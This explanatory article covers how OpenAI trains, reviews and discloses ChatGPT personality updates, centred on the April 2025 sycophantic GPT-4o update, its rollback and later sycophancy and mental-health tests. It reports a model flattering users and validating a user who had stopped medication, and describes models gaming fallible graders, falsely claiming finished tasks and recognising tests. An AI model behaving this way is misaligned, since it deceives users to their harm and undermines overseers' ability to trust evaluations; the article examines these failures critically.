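# How OpenAI reviews, ships and discloses ChatGPT personality updates

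## How a personality update is made and which checks it passes

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, has a default tone, style and manner. These include how warm it sounds, how long its answers usually are, how often it uses bullet points or emoji, and how readily it agrees or objects. OpenAI changes these defaults several times a year, and "personality update" here means any such change. Many are small, such as one in March 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that cut down on teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…". But even a small update reaches many people, since ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

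In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made the chatbot so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is pleasing the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) then explained how the company trains, reviews and releases such updates, and the post is still the main source on the process.

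Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own posts and its system cards, the documents that report safety tests for big new models. The rest comes from journalists who spoke to employees. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, but individual claims come from far fewer people. Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, attributes one finding to four employees and another to one. OpenAI and The New York Times agree that expert testers had doubts about the April model before launch, but neither has published enough for an outsider to rerun the tests.

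### Three ways to change how ChatGPT talks

OpenAI can retrain the model it has, edit the instructions that the model receives, or put another model in its place.

The GPT-4o update of March 27, 2025 is an example of retraining. OpenAI described the new version as more intuitive and collaborative and slightly more concise, with fewer emoji and nested headings. Two months earlier, OpenAI had made the same model "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage" and asked users what they thought of it, so the March retraining moved emoji use back in the other direction.

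The second method is to change the system prompt, a block of hidden instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation and that the model processes along with whatever the user types. A new sentence there can change the tone of every answer without any new training. OpenAI updated the system prompt on January 22, 2026, under the heading "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", to make GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model for everyday messages, more conversational and better at fitting its tone to the context. This method is also quicker. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a first repair before it brought the older model back.

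Users can't always tell which method OpenAI used. On February 10, 2026, less than three weeks after the system prompt edit, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Instant would now be "more measured and grounded in tone". Nothing in the note indicates whether the company had retrained the model or rewritten its instructions.

OpenAI can also change the default model, which answers unless the user picks another. On May 5, 2026, it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported fewer gratuitous emoji, better accuracy and more personalization, and warned that even subtle changes of tone can set off a backlash. Paying users could keep the previous model for a while. The default changed again in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and users on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna.

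OpenAI also combines these methods. On August 6, 2026, it retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users' everyday chats and, in the same announcement, made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on the Free and Go plans. To show the new style, it used a question about cycling across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The older GPT-5.5 Instant answers "probably yes", then gives a bulleted list on rain, wind and temperature, a caveat about mist and advice on shirts. The retuned model answers yes, mentions the headwind and suggests a light layer. The retuned version is available only in the Chat part of ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't change the GPT-5.6 Sol behind its coding and office tools, so two versions with different styles now share the same name.

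### Post-training and reward signals

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant and gives it most of its personality. OpenAI described two steps in this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and the training system scores them. The system then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this over many prompts shapes habits that nobody wrote down as rules.

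The scores come from several reward signals. OpenAI said these are meant to capture whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published principles, and whether users like it. The signals carry different weights, and OpenAI attributed much of the final behavior to that weighting.

A calculation shows why. Suppose the total reward is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ scores accuracy, r₂ scores user approval, and the weights add up to 1. OpenAI gave neither its formula nor its weights, so these numbers are only an illustration. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.58. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.60, so training now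 pushes the model toward flattery even though the accuracy scores haven't changed.

OpenAI starts from its written principles, then uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to teach the model how to apply them, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI said that when it makes an update, it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one candidate model for review. This is efficient, but changes that each worked well alone can cause problems together, and it is then hard to tell which ones are responsible. In its early diagnosis, OpenAI attributed the problems with the April 2025 update to this kind of interaction.

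OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. That is one every two to three months. The release notes list six dated updates between August 2024 and April 2025, and OpenAI didn't specify which five it counted. The September 2024 entry covers only file uploads and memory, so it may be the one OpenAI left out.

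### The Model Spec and the people behind the tone

OpenAI published the principles in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave that first appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the version in force in April 2025 called for a default conversational style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". That version also discouraged sycophancy. Warmth and flattery are similar, and the Spec leaves the distinction between them to be worked out in training.

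In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the Spec partly describes how its models behave and partly sets a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the current models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final text. The Spec treats tone and style as weak defaults, which the model may drop on a hint from the context. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer, and only an explicit instruction can override them. The model may well answer slang with slang, but it should not agree with a user just because he plainly hopes to hear that he is right.

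In September 2025 OpenAI added a section committing to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This matters for personality updates because OpenAI's review process also considers how much people use a new model.

The latest rewrite of the Spec, dated October 29, 2026, organizes it under five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI had dropped most of its style rules and admitted that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. The Spec still bans telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI also removed the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" as style guidance, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that neither is a matter of style. The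 cuts leave outsiders with less public text against which to judge a new tone.

Until 2025, a team of roughly 14 researchers called Model Behavior shaped how ChatGPT talked. According to Khaleej Times, they also ran the hands-on test of new versions before release. In August 2025 OpenAI merged the team into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) reported the merger from a staff memo seen by TechCrunch. The researchers who had judged ChatGPT's tone now reported to the head of the group that trains it. That probably makes it easier to turn a complaint about tone into a training change, though it may also make it harder for them to delay a colleague's model.

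The work appears to have moved again since then. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* lists ChatGPT's default character as the responsibility of a Model Experience team, which uses human data, evaluations, reward models and post-training. By that description, the same team helps set the target, build the tests and train the model toward both.

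### The order of review in May 2025

Once OpenAI has a candidate, it reviews it before release. What follows is the sequence as OpenAI set it out in May 2025.

Staff first run offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts without live users. These evaluations measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

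Expert testing, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", comes next. Experienced model designers who know the Spec well talk to the model at length and judge, partly by taste, whether it feels helpful and respectful.

Safety evaluations test whether the model meets OpenAI's safety standards, including in high-stakes conversations about subjects such as suicide or health. If the model might be among the world's most capable, OpenAI also tests whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to break its safeguards (red teaming).

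OpenAI runs A/B tests that give the candidate to a small number of users. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

OpenAI then makes its decision by weighing all these results against each other. It did not name a person or committee that makes the decision. In April 2025, it gave favorable user data more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

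During the rollout, the new model reaches all remaining users, which took about two days in the April case. Staff keep monitoring usage and feedback because some problems appear only at full scale.

The order of the checks is partly uncertain. OpenAI's description establishes only that the A/B test comes after the safety checks. The New York Times account, as reprinted by Khaleej Times, places the vibe check after the comparison with live users. Users had already preferred the candidate, known inside the company as HH, when the Model Behavior team found that it "felt off". If that was the real order, the experts were arguing against a good result that everyone had already seen, which is a weaker position than raising a doubt before any numbers exist.

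### Which checks could stop a launch

In May 2025, only the safety evaluations could formally block a release, and OpenAI said these tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They typically guard against the model giving harmful help to someone who asks for it. Flattering an ordinary user into a bad decision is a different kind of failure because the user has no malicious intent.

OpenAI was extending its tests to misbehavior by the model itself, such as hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but it had used those results more to track overall progress than to stop a launch. It considered offline scores, vibe checks and A/B results when deciding whether to launch a model, and could have held one back because of any of them, but was not required to.

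A personality update could also skip some of the more intensive checks. OpenAI reserved its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons for models that might be at the frontier, and red teaming for those models and risky new kinds of product. It published system cards only for big new launches. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that this was "not a new frontier-class model". The public could therefore expect little more than a release note for a retrained version of a familiar model. The May 2025 account explains how OpenAI reviews newly trained models but describes no procedure for reviewing edits to the system prompt, though a few lines in that prompt can alter the tone of every conversation.

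None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, and emotional reliance, the company's term for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. But none of that work was part of the launch process when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the April 2025 candidate.

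## The April 2025 update and why it was withdrawn

OpenAI had an early hint of trouble in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who described having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that it understood them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman asked several colleagues to investigate the emails. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it couldn't tell how common such exchanges were.

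The New York Times made the emails public in November 2025, in the investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted. The dates and training details come mostly from the post-mortem OpenAI published on May 2, 2025.

### How HH won

For the April update, engineers built many new versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding and also at fuzzier traits such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

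The second of those results mattered because the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, was less happy with HH. According to Khaleej Times, the team found the model too eager to keep a conversation going and too quick to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

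OpenAI had good offline scores, a good A/B result and a complaint from testers that nobody could quantify. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, estimated in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that a company in this position has on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release. He argued that engineers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling. He added that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that testers can end up doubting their own judgment. This makes the decision easier to understand, but OpenAI had testers to catch problems that the metrics didn't show, and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

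### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", while OpenAI mentioned only "subtle changes" to the way the model responds in its release note. By Saturday he had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

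Users were posting examples by then. The best known came from Reddit, where someone had pitched ChatGPT a joke business selling literal "shit on a stick". The chatbot called the idea "absolutely brilliant", praised the plan's handling of safety and marketing, and said it was "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the title of the Reddit post, ChatGPT also advised the user to put $30,000 into it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called this his favorite example in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* and quoted the reply at length.

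In a more worrying exchange, a user whose X account often criticizes AI posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left his family because they were making radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT's reply, printed in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), thanked him for his trust, praised him for taking control of his life and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." It did not suggest that he talk to a doctor.

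Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, wrote to ChatGPT in misspelled, ungrammatical English and asked about his IQ. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, higher than at least 98% of people, and said that comparing him to most people almost insulted the quality of his mind.

These are screenshots that people chose to share, and the prompts were jokes or deliberate tests. They show that the model could answer like this, but not how often it did, and OpenAI gave no rate in either of its posts on the episode. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said that some users found the outgoing, emoji-rich version creative and inspiring, especially for brainstorming. OpenAI still treated the problem as more than a matter of taste, saying that the model went beyond flattery and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

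By Sunday, April 27, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced on X that OpenAI had "found an antidote" and that GPT-4o should already be slightly better.

OpenAI doesn't normally publish these hidden instructions, but an outsider who specializes in extracting them had copies from before and after the edit, and Willison compared the two. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to "try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". In the new one, it told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

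On Monday, April 28, the ChatGPT teams met in an impromptu war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the older model back first, overnight. Altman said on Tuesday, April 29, that paying users would have it later that day. Lambert estimated that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

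### The cause OpenAI gave

In a short first explanation on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had drifted toward answers that were supportive but insincere. A user rates an answer within seconds of reading it, but the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear, so training on quick ratings teaches a model little about that harm.

In a fuller post-mortem three days later, OpenAI said the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not explain what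 the primary signal consists of.

An invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose that training uses only two signals, the primary one and the thumbs ratings, and that thumbs carry a share t of the total weight. The reward for a reply is then

R = (1 − t) × primary score + t × thumbs score.

For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a poor short story, with the reply scored by giving weight t to thumbs ratings and 1 − t to the primary signal. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is 0.8 − 0.3t for the honest reply and 0.6 + 0.3t for the flattering one. The totals are equal when 0.6t = 0.2, or t = 1/3, and the flattering reply scores higher when t is above that.

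| Share of weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Below one third, training still favors honesty, though by a shrinking margin. Above it, training favors flattery.

With the same numbers, testing each change separately might miss the problem. Suppose three changes each move 0.15 of the weight from the primary signal to something that rewards agreement as much as thumbs ratings do. With one change in place, the honest reply wins by 0.755 to 0.645. With any two, it still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. With all three, the primary signal's share is 0.45 and the flattering reply wins by 0.735 to 0.665. An engineer who tested each change alone, and even every pair, would have seen only a narrower lead for the honest reply. OpenAI identified only one of its changes as a new reward signal,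 so the real interaction was surely more complicated.

Lambert quoted an explanation for why thumbs ratings favor flattery from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company. Schulman thought sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Someone who has written a short story, for example, is a poor judge of a review of it. Lambert also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, but he suspected that thumbs-up is partly a response to pleasing talk.

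OpenAI did not say how it turned clicks into a reward. Lambert guessed that it trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. This one would have had to learn from single answers, which he called unusual but possible. Because a reward model only approximates what users like, heavy training against it can teach the chatbot habits that earn high predicted ratings without making its answers good. Researchers call this over-optimization, and Lambert thought it had probably happened here. He also argued that reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to raise. If he is right, the fixed scores in the example understate the problem, since the model would keep finding replies that score better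 on thumbs.

It's unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time they had shaped the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI described the ratings in its first post as an ordinary part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. The company may have used them earlier in a weaker or less direct form.

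Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert pointed out that features like this are very hard to test before launch, because testers would need to imitate the histories of many kinds of users.

#### Was it the system prompt, or deliberate?

OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the problem, although the prompt had looked like the cause for a day or two. McLaughlin had written that OpenAI launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and the line seemed to fit that description. Willison at first believed that it was the cause, then added a correction. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI edited the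 prompt as a stopgap while it replaced the model.

This agrees with what people who train models said at the time. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that once training has made a model sycophantic, the habit is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI could not simply switch it off with instructions. Jang made a similar point in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that she considered system prompts too imprecise to control behavior as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

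Lambert called the flattery a simple error of training and evaluation, but wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because users objected. People who train the behavior of models at the leading companies had told him they weren't thinking at all about keeping users hooked. Jang also said the flattery was unintentional.

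They may well be right about the trainers, but OpenAI also chose among finished candidates, and it picked HH partly because users came back to it more often. A company can end up with a flattering model without aiming for one if it builds many versions and picks the one that users like and return to most. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, made a similar argument in posts that VentureBeat quoted. He said people shouldn't blame one company's mistake, because shaping a model's personality with A/B tests would inevitably produce suck-ups. "Inevitably" is too strong, since OpenAI could have rejected HH, but the incentive he described was present in April.

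### Did anyone call it sycophancy before launch?

OpenAI and The New York Times differ on how clear the testers' doubts were.

In the post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn’t explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". It said some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. By this account, the company had good numbers and only a vague sense that something was wrong.

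The New York Times gave a more definite account, reporting that the Model Behavior team objected to excessive validation and created the Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before OpenAI decided to launch. By this account, the team's specialists had identified the fault fairly precisely, regardless of what they wrote on a test form.

The accounts are compatible if OpenAI's sentence is read narrowly. The company admitted that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Perhaps the Slack channel was part of that discussion, but nobody wrote "sycophancy" in the formal results of the hands-on test. OpenAI's statement would then be literally true, but the post-mortem would still mislead readers about how much the team knew.

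Neither source is neutral. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing failure a week after it happened and had reason to understate the warnings. The newspaper relied on employees recalling events from months earlier, some of them anonymously. Still, three people described the channel, and their account of the complaint matches what users saw a few days later. On balance, the team probably knew what was wrong but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

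If the testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong, OpenAI mainly needed better tests. If they had recognized sycophancy and been overruled, a new test would help only if the company was also willing to act on a bad result.

Internal documents could settle the matter. In July 2025, four former US government technology officials wrote in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) that outsiders still didn't know who had authorized the release, what score a model needed for deployment, or what reports of sycophancy OpenAI's own testers and researchers had written. On June 12, 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 42 state attorneys general sought some of the same material when it subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

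### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that the restored model had "more balanced" behavior. The New York Times identified it as GG, the version OpenAI had released in late March, and reported that GG also had a sycophancy problem.

On the Sunday night of the prompt edit, Altman complained on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The update before April's was the one of March 27, so his complaint covered that one too. When OpenAI later rolled back the April update, it still restored the March 27 version. According to Khaleej Times, that version had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose by going back further.

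One source differs from the others on which model OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, named a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it had reverted "the most recent update", and undoing only the April update would bring back the March version.

It is hard to say how sycophantic GG was, because OpenAI published no measurements comparing it with HH or with earlier versions. A model described as "more balanced" could still flatter people too much. The emails to Altman suggest that the problem began before HH. GG came out only in the last days of March, so some of those emails may be about the version before it.

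GG also stayed in use far longer than HH. Between the rollback and August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, the release notes list only one change to GPT-4o, an edit to its instructions for generating images. The New York Times described ChatGPT as having been a yes-man for some people throughout that spring and summer. It found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper didn't sort these cases by model version, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Even so, HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for a problem that lasted months.

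### The six promised changes

In the post-mortem, OpenAI announced six changes to its process:

1. It would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
2. It would in some cases add an "alpha" phase, in which users who volunteer try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
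3. It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
4. It would improve its offline evaluations and its A/B experiments.
5. It would get better at testing whether models follow the principles in the Model Spec.
6. It would announce updates to the models in ChatGPT whether they were "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations.

Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second. He compared it to the report a good engineering team writes after an outage, though this one covered a fault in a chatbot's personality. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He called the new precautions sensible and considered the promise of proper release notes the most significant.

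Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but harshly criticized what it revealed. He was stunned that bad behavior had not already been grounds for stopping a launch. He argued that if expert testers collectively feel that something is off, OpenAI should at least find out why before releasing the model. He would have given the testers a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch had to persuade them first. He also thought that OpenAI tested for particular faults and had no good way of noticing others, and he wanted a test for every desired behavior in the Model Spec.

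Mowshowitz also noticed that none of the six changes stops OpenAI from using thumbs ratings as a reward, although the company had named those ratings as part of the cause. In its first post, OpenAI had said only that it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI arguably needed to change little. Staff noticed the fault within two days of the full rollout, softened it that night and removed it by Tuesday, and the company could still go back to the previous model. Stricter review would also delay improvements that people want, and HH was meant to be better at science and coding as well as more pleasant. If odd-feeling models are as common as Lambert believes, blocking launches because of unease would hold back many harmless updates. Lambert found it impressive, in some ways, that such failures don't happen more often, but he wrote that OpenAI now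 had to take any change to a model very seriously.

This argument is weakened by the fact that OpenAI can't rely on repairing the next bad update as quickly. It caught HH quickly because the model's flattery was so absurd that people joked about it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A subtler model would have given users less to screenshot and might have kept its good ratings for months. The repair was also less complete than the argument assumes, because OpenAI returned its 500 million weekly users to a version that its chief executive had just called too sycophantic.

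## Offline evaluations for sycophancy and emotional reliance

In April 2025, a sycophancy test could have given the testers who disliked HH a score to support their complaint. Such a test might also detect a model that flatters people more subtly than HH did. OpenAI published its first results from such a test on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5.

### How the test works

The test starts from a fixed set of conversations in which a model could plausibly respond badly. For example, a user might share a mediocre poem, or announce a rash decision and ask for support. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's own set as predefined messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad response. The model under test writes the next reply, a grader scores it, and the scores combine into one number. Every candidate model answers the same messages, so engineers can compare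 candidates before users see any of them.

The grader is usually another language model, because people can't read thousands of replies for every candidate. OpenAI uses language models to check replies against its content policies. For sycophancy, it wrote only that it "assigned a score reflecting the level of sycophancy", without naming the grader. The grader was probably a model, since OpenAI also used the score in training, which involves far more replies than people could read.

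Flattery is harder to grade than a factual error because whether praise is sycophantic depends on the quality of what is being praised. To grade the reply "This is a strong plan", the grader has to assess the plan itself, and if it overrates the plan, it will miss the flattery.

### GPT-5's sycophancy scores

The card compared GPT-4o with two new models. The fast one, gpt-5-main, answered most questions in ChatGPT, while gpt-5-thinking reasoned at length before replying.

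| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

The score for gpt-5-main is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and the score for gpt-5-thinking is 72% lower. OpenAI credited post-training for the improvement.

OpenAI didn't explain the scale behind the 0.145 score, which could be the share of replies that the grader called sycophantic or an average of milder and more severe marks. It also didn't give the number of conversations or a margin of error.

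OpenAI also left HH out of the table. The GPT-4o listed there is the version in use shortly before GPT-5 came out, months after the rollback. A score for HH would have shown whether the test detects the failure that made it necessary. A score of 0.4 would clearly have raised an alarm in April, while a score of 0.15 would have meant that the test missed the problem. OpenAI presumably kept a copy of the model and could have tested it.

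### The grader problem

OpenAI used the sycophancy score as a reward signal during training. This created a new risk of the over-optimization that Lambert suspected in April, because the grader may reward something other than what the engineers wanted.

A grader's score can differ substantially from the true rate of sycophancy. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30 of 100 test conversations, 20 times with gushing praise and 10 times by quietly going along with a bad idea. If the grader catches 90% of the gushing replies but only 20% of the quiet ones, it flags 18 + 2 = 20 replies, for a score of 0.20 when the true rate is 0.30.

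Training then mostly removes the flattery that the grader can detect. Afterwards the model produces 4 gushing replies and 16 that quietly go along with the user, so the grader flags 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8 replies on average, for a score of 0.068. The score has dropped by two thirds, but the number of flattering replies has dropped by only one third, from 30 to 20, and most of those 20 are the kind users are least likely to notice.

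OpenAI acknowledged this risk in the deception section of the GPT-5 system card, where it wrote that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its examples were models that claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't, but the same mechanism would apply to flattery.

OpenAI has also had to correct a flaw in HealthBench, its public test of medical answers. Graders give points for meeting checklist items, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI now subtracts points for length. On the professional version of the test, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, so its score fell from 56.6 to 54.0, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 models. A sycophancy grader could have a similar weakness, such as treating any reply that contains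 a criticism as honest.

Comparing a grader's judgments with people's is one way to find such flaws. For GPT-5, OpenAI did this with the grader that looks for factual errors. People agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. OpenAI reported no such comparison for sycophancy.

Engineers can also keep the test separate from training. OpenAI did this a year later for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. The company also built several tests of the model's obedience to restrictions only after training had ended. It described no such separation for GPT-5's sycophancy test. If the same grader supplied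 both the training reward and the published score of 0.052, that score partly measures how well gpt-5-main had learned to score well with that grader.

Newer models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on coding tasks from its own staff, the model's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates may not apply to everyday chats about poems and business plans. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the problem well, though only from his impression as a user, when he calls GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly".

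The best evidence that GPT-5 really improved is that OpenAI also measured a large drop in sycophancy in live conversations, during early A/B tests. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a similar grader may have judged those replies too. But real messages are far more varied than a fixed test set, and a model that had only learned to pass the offline test would probably have done worse on them. GPT-5 was very likely less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

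### Tests for emotional reliance and mental health

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI had published no scores for its emotional reliance or its replies to people in mental distress. OpenAI said these areas were hard to measure, partly because such conversations seemed to be rare, and that it was consulting clinicians about its definitions and methods. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbots, cites legal filings that use the GPT-5 system card as evidence of "woefully inadequate" testing for behavior that could lead to tragedies. The filings present only one side of a lawsuit, but the card did not include results for either subject.

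OpenAI published tests for emotional reliance and mental health on October 27, 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. They accompanied an October 3 update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update. The emotional reliance test checks whether replies break OpenAI's policies on that subject. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The score for each test, which OpenAI labels "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that break no relevant policy.

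OpenAI ran the tests on the October version and, retrospectively, on the August 15 version, which it had released to make GPT-5 warmer.

| Test (higher is better) | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The August version broke the policy in about 49% of the emotional reliance cases and 73% of the mental health cases, compared with 2.4% and 7.4% for the October version. The August version had been the default for seven weeks, and OpenAI had neither test when it launched that version.

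A model can be honest about people's poems and still go along with a delusion, so a good sycophancy score doesn't guarantee a good mental health score. Of the three models in the August sycophancy table, gpt-5-thinking did best, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that it scored only 0.466 on mental health.

By November 2025, OpenAI had added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance to the safety review it conducts before a release. It published no pass mark for either.

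### Why these are not everyday failure rates

OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were already giving poor answers, and it warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A score of 0.273 therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with people who had delusions.

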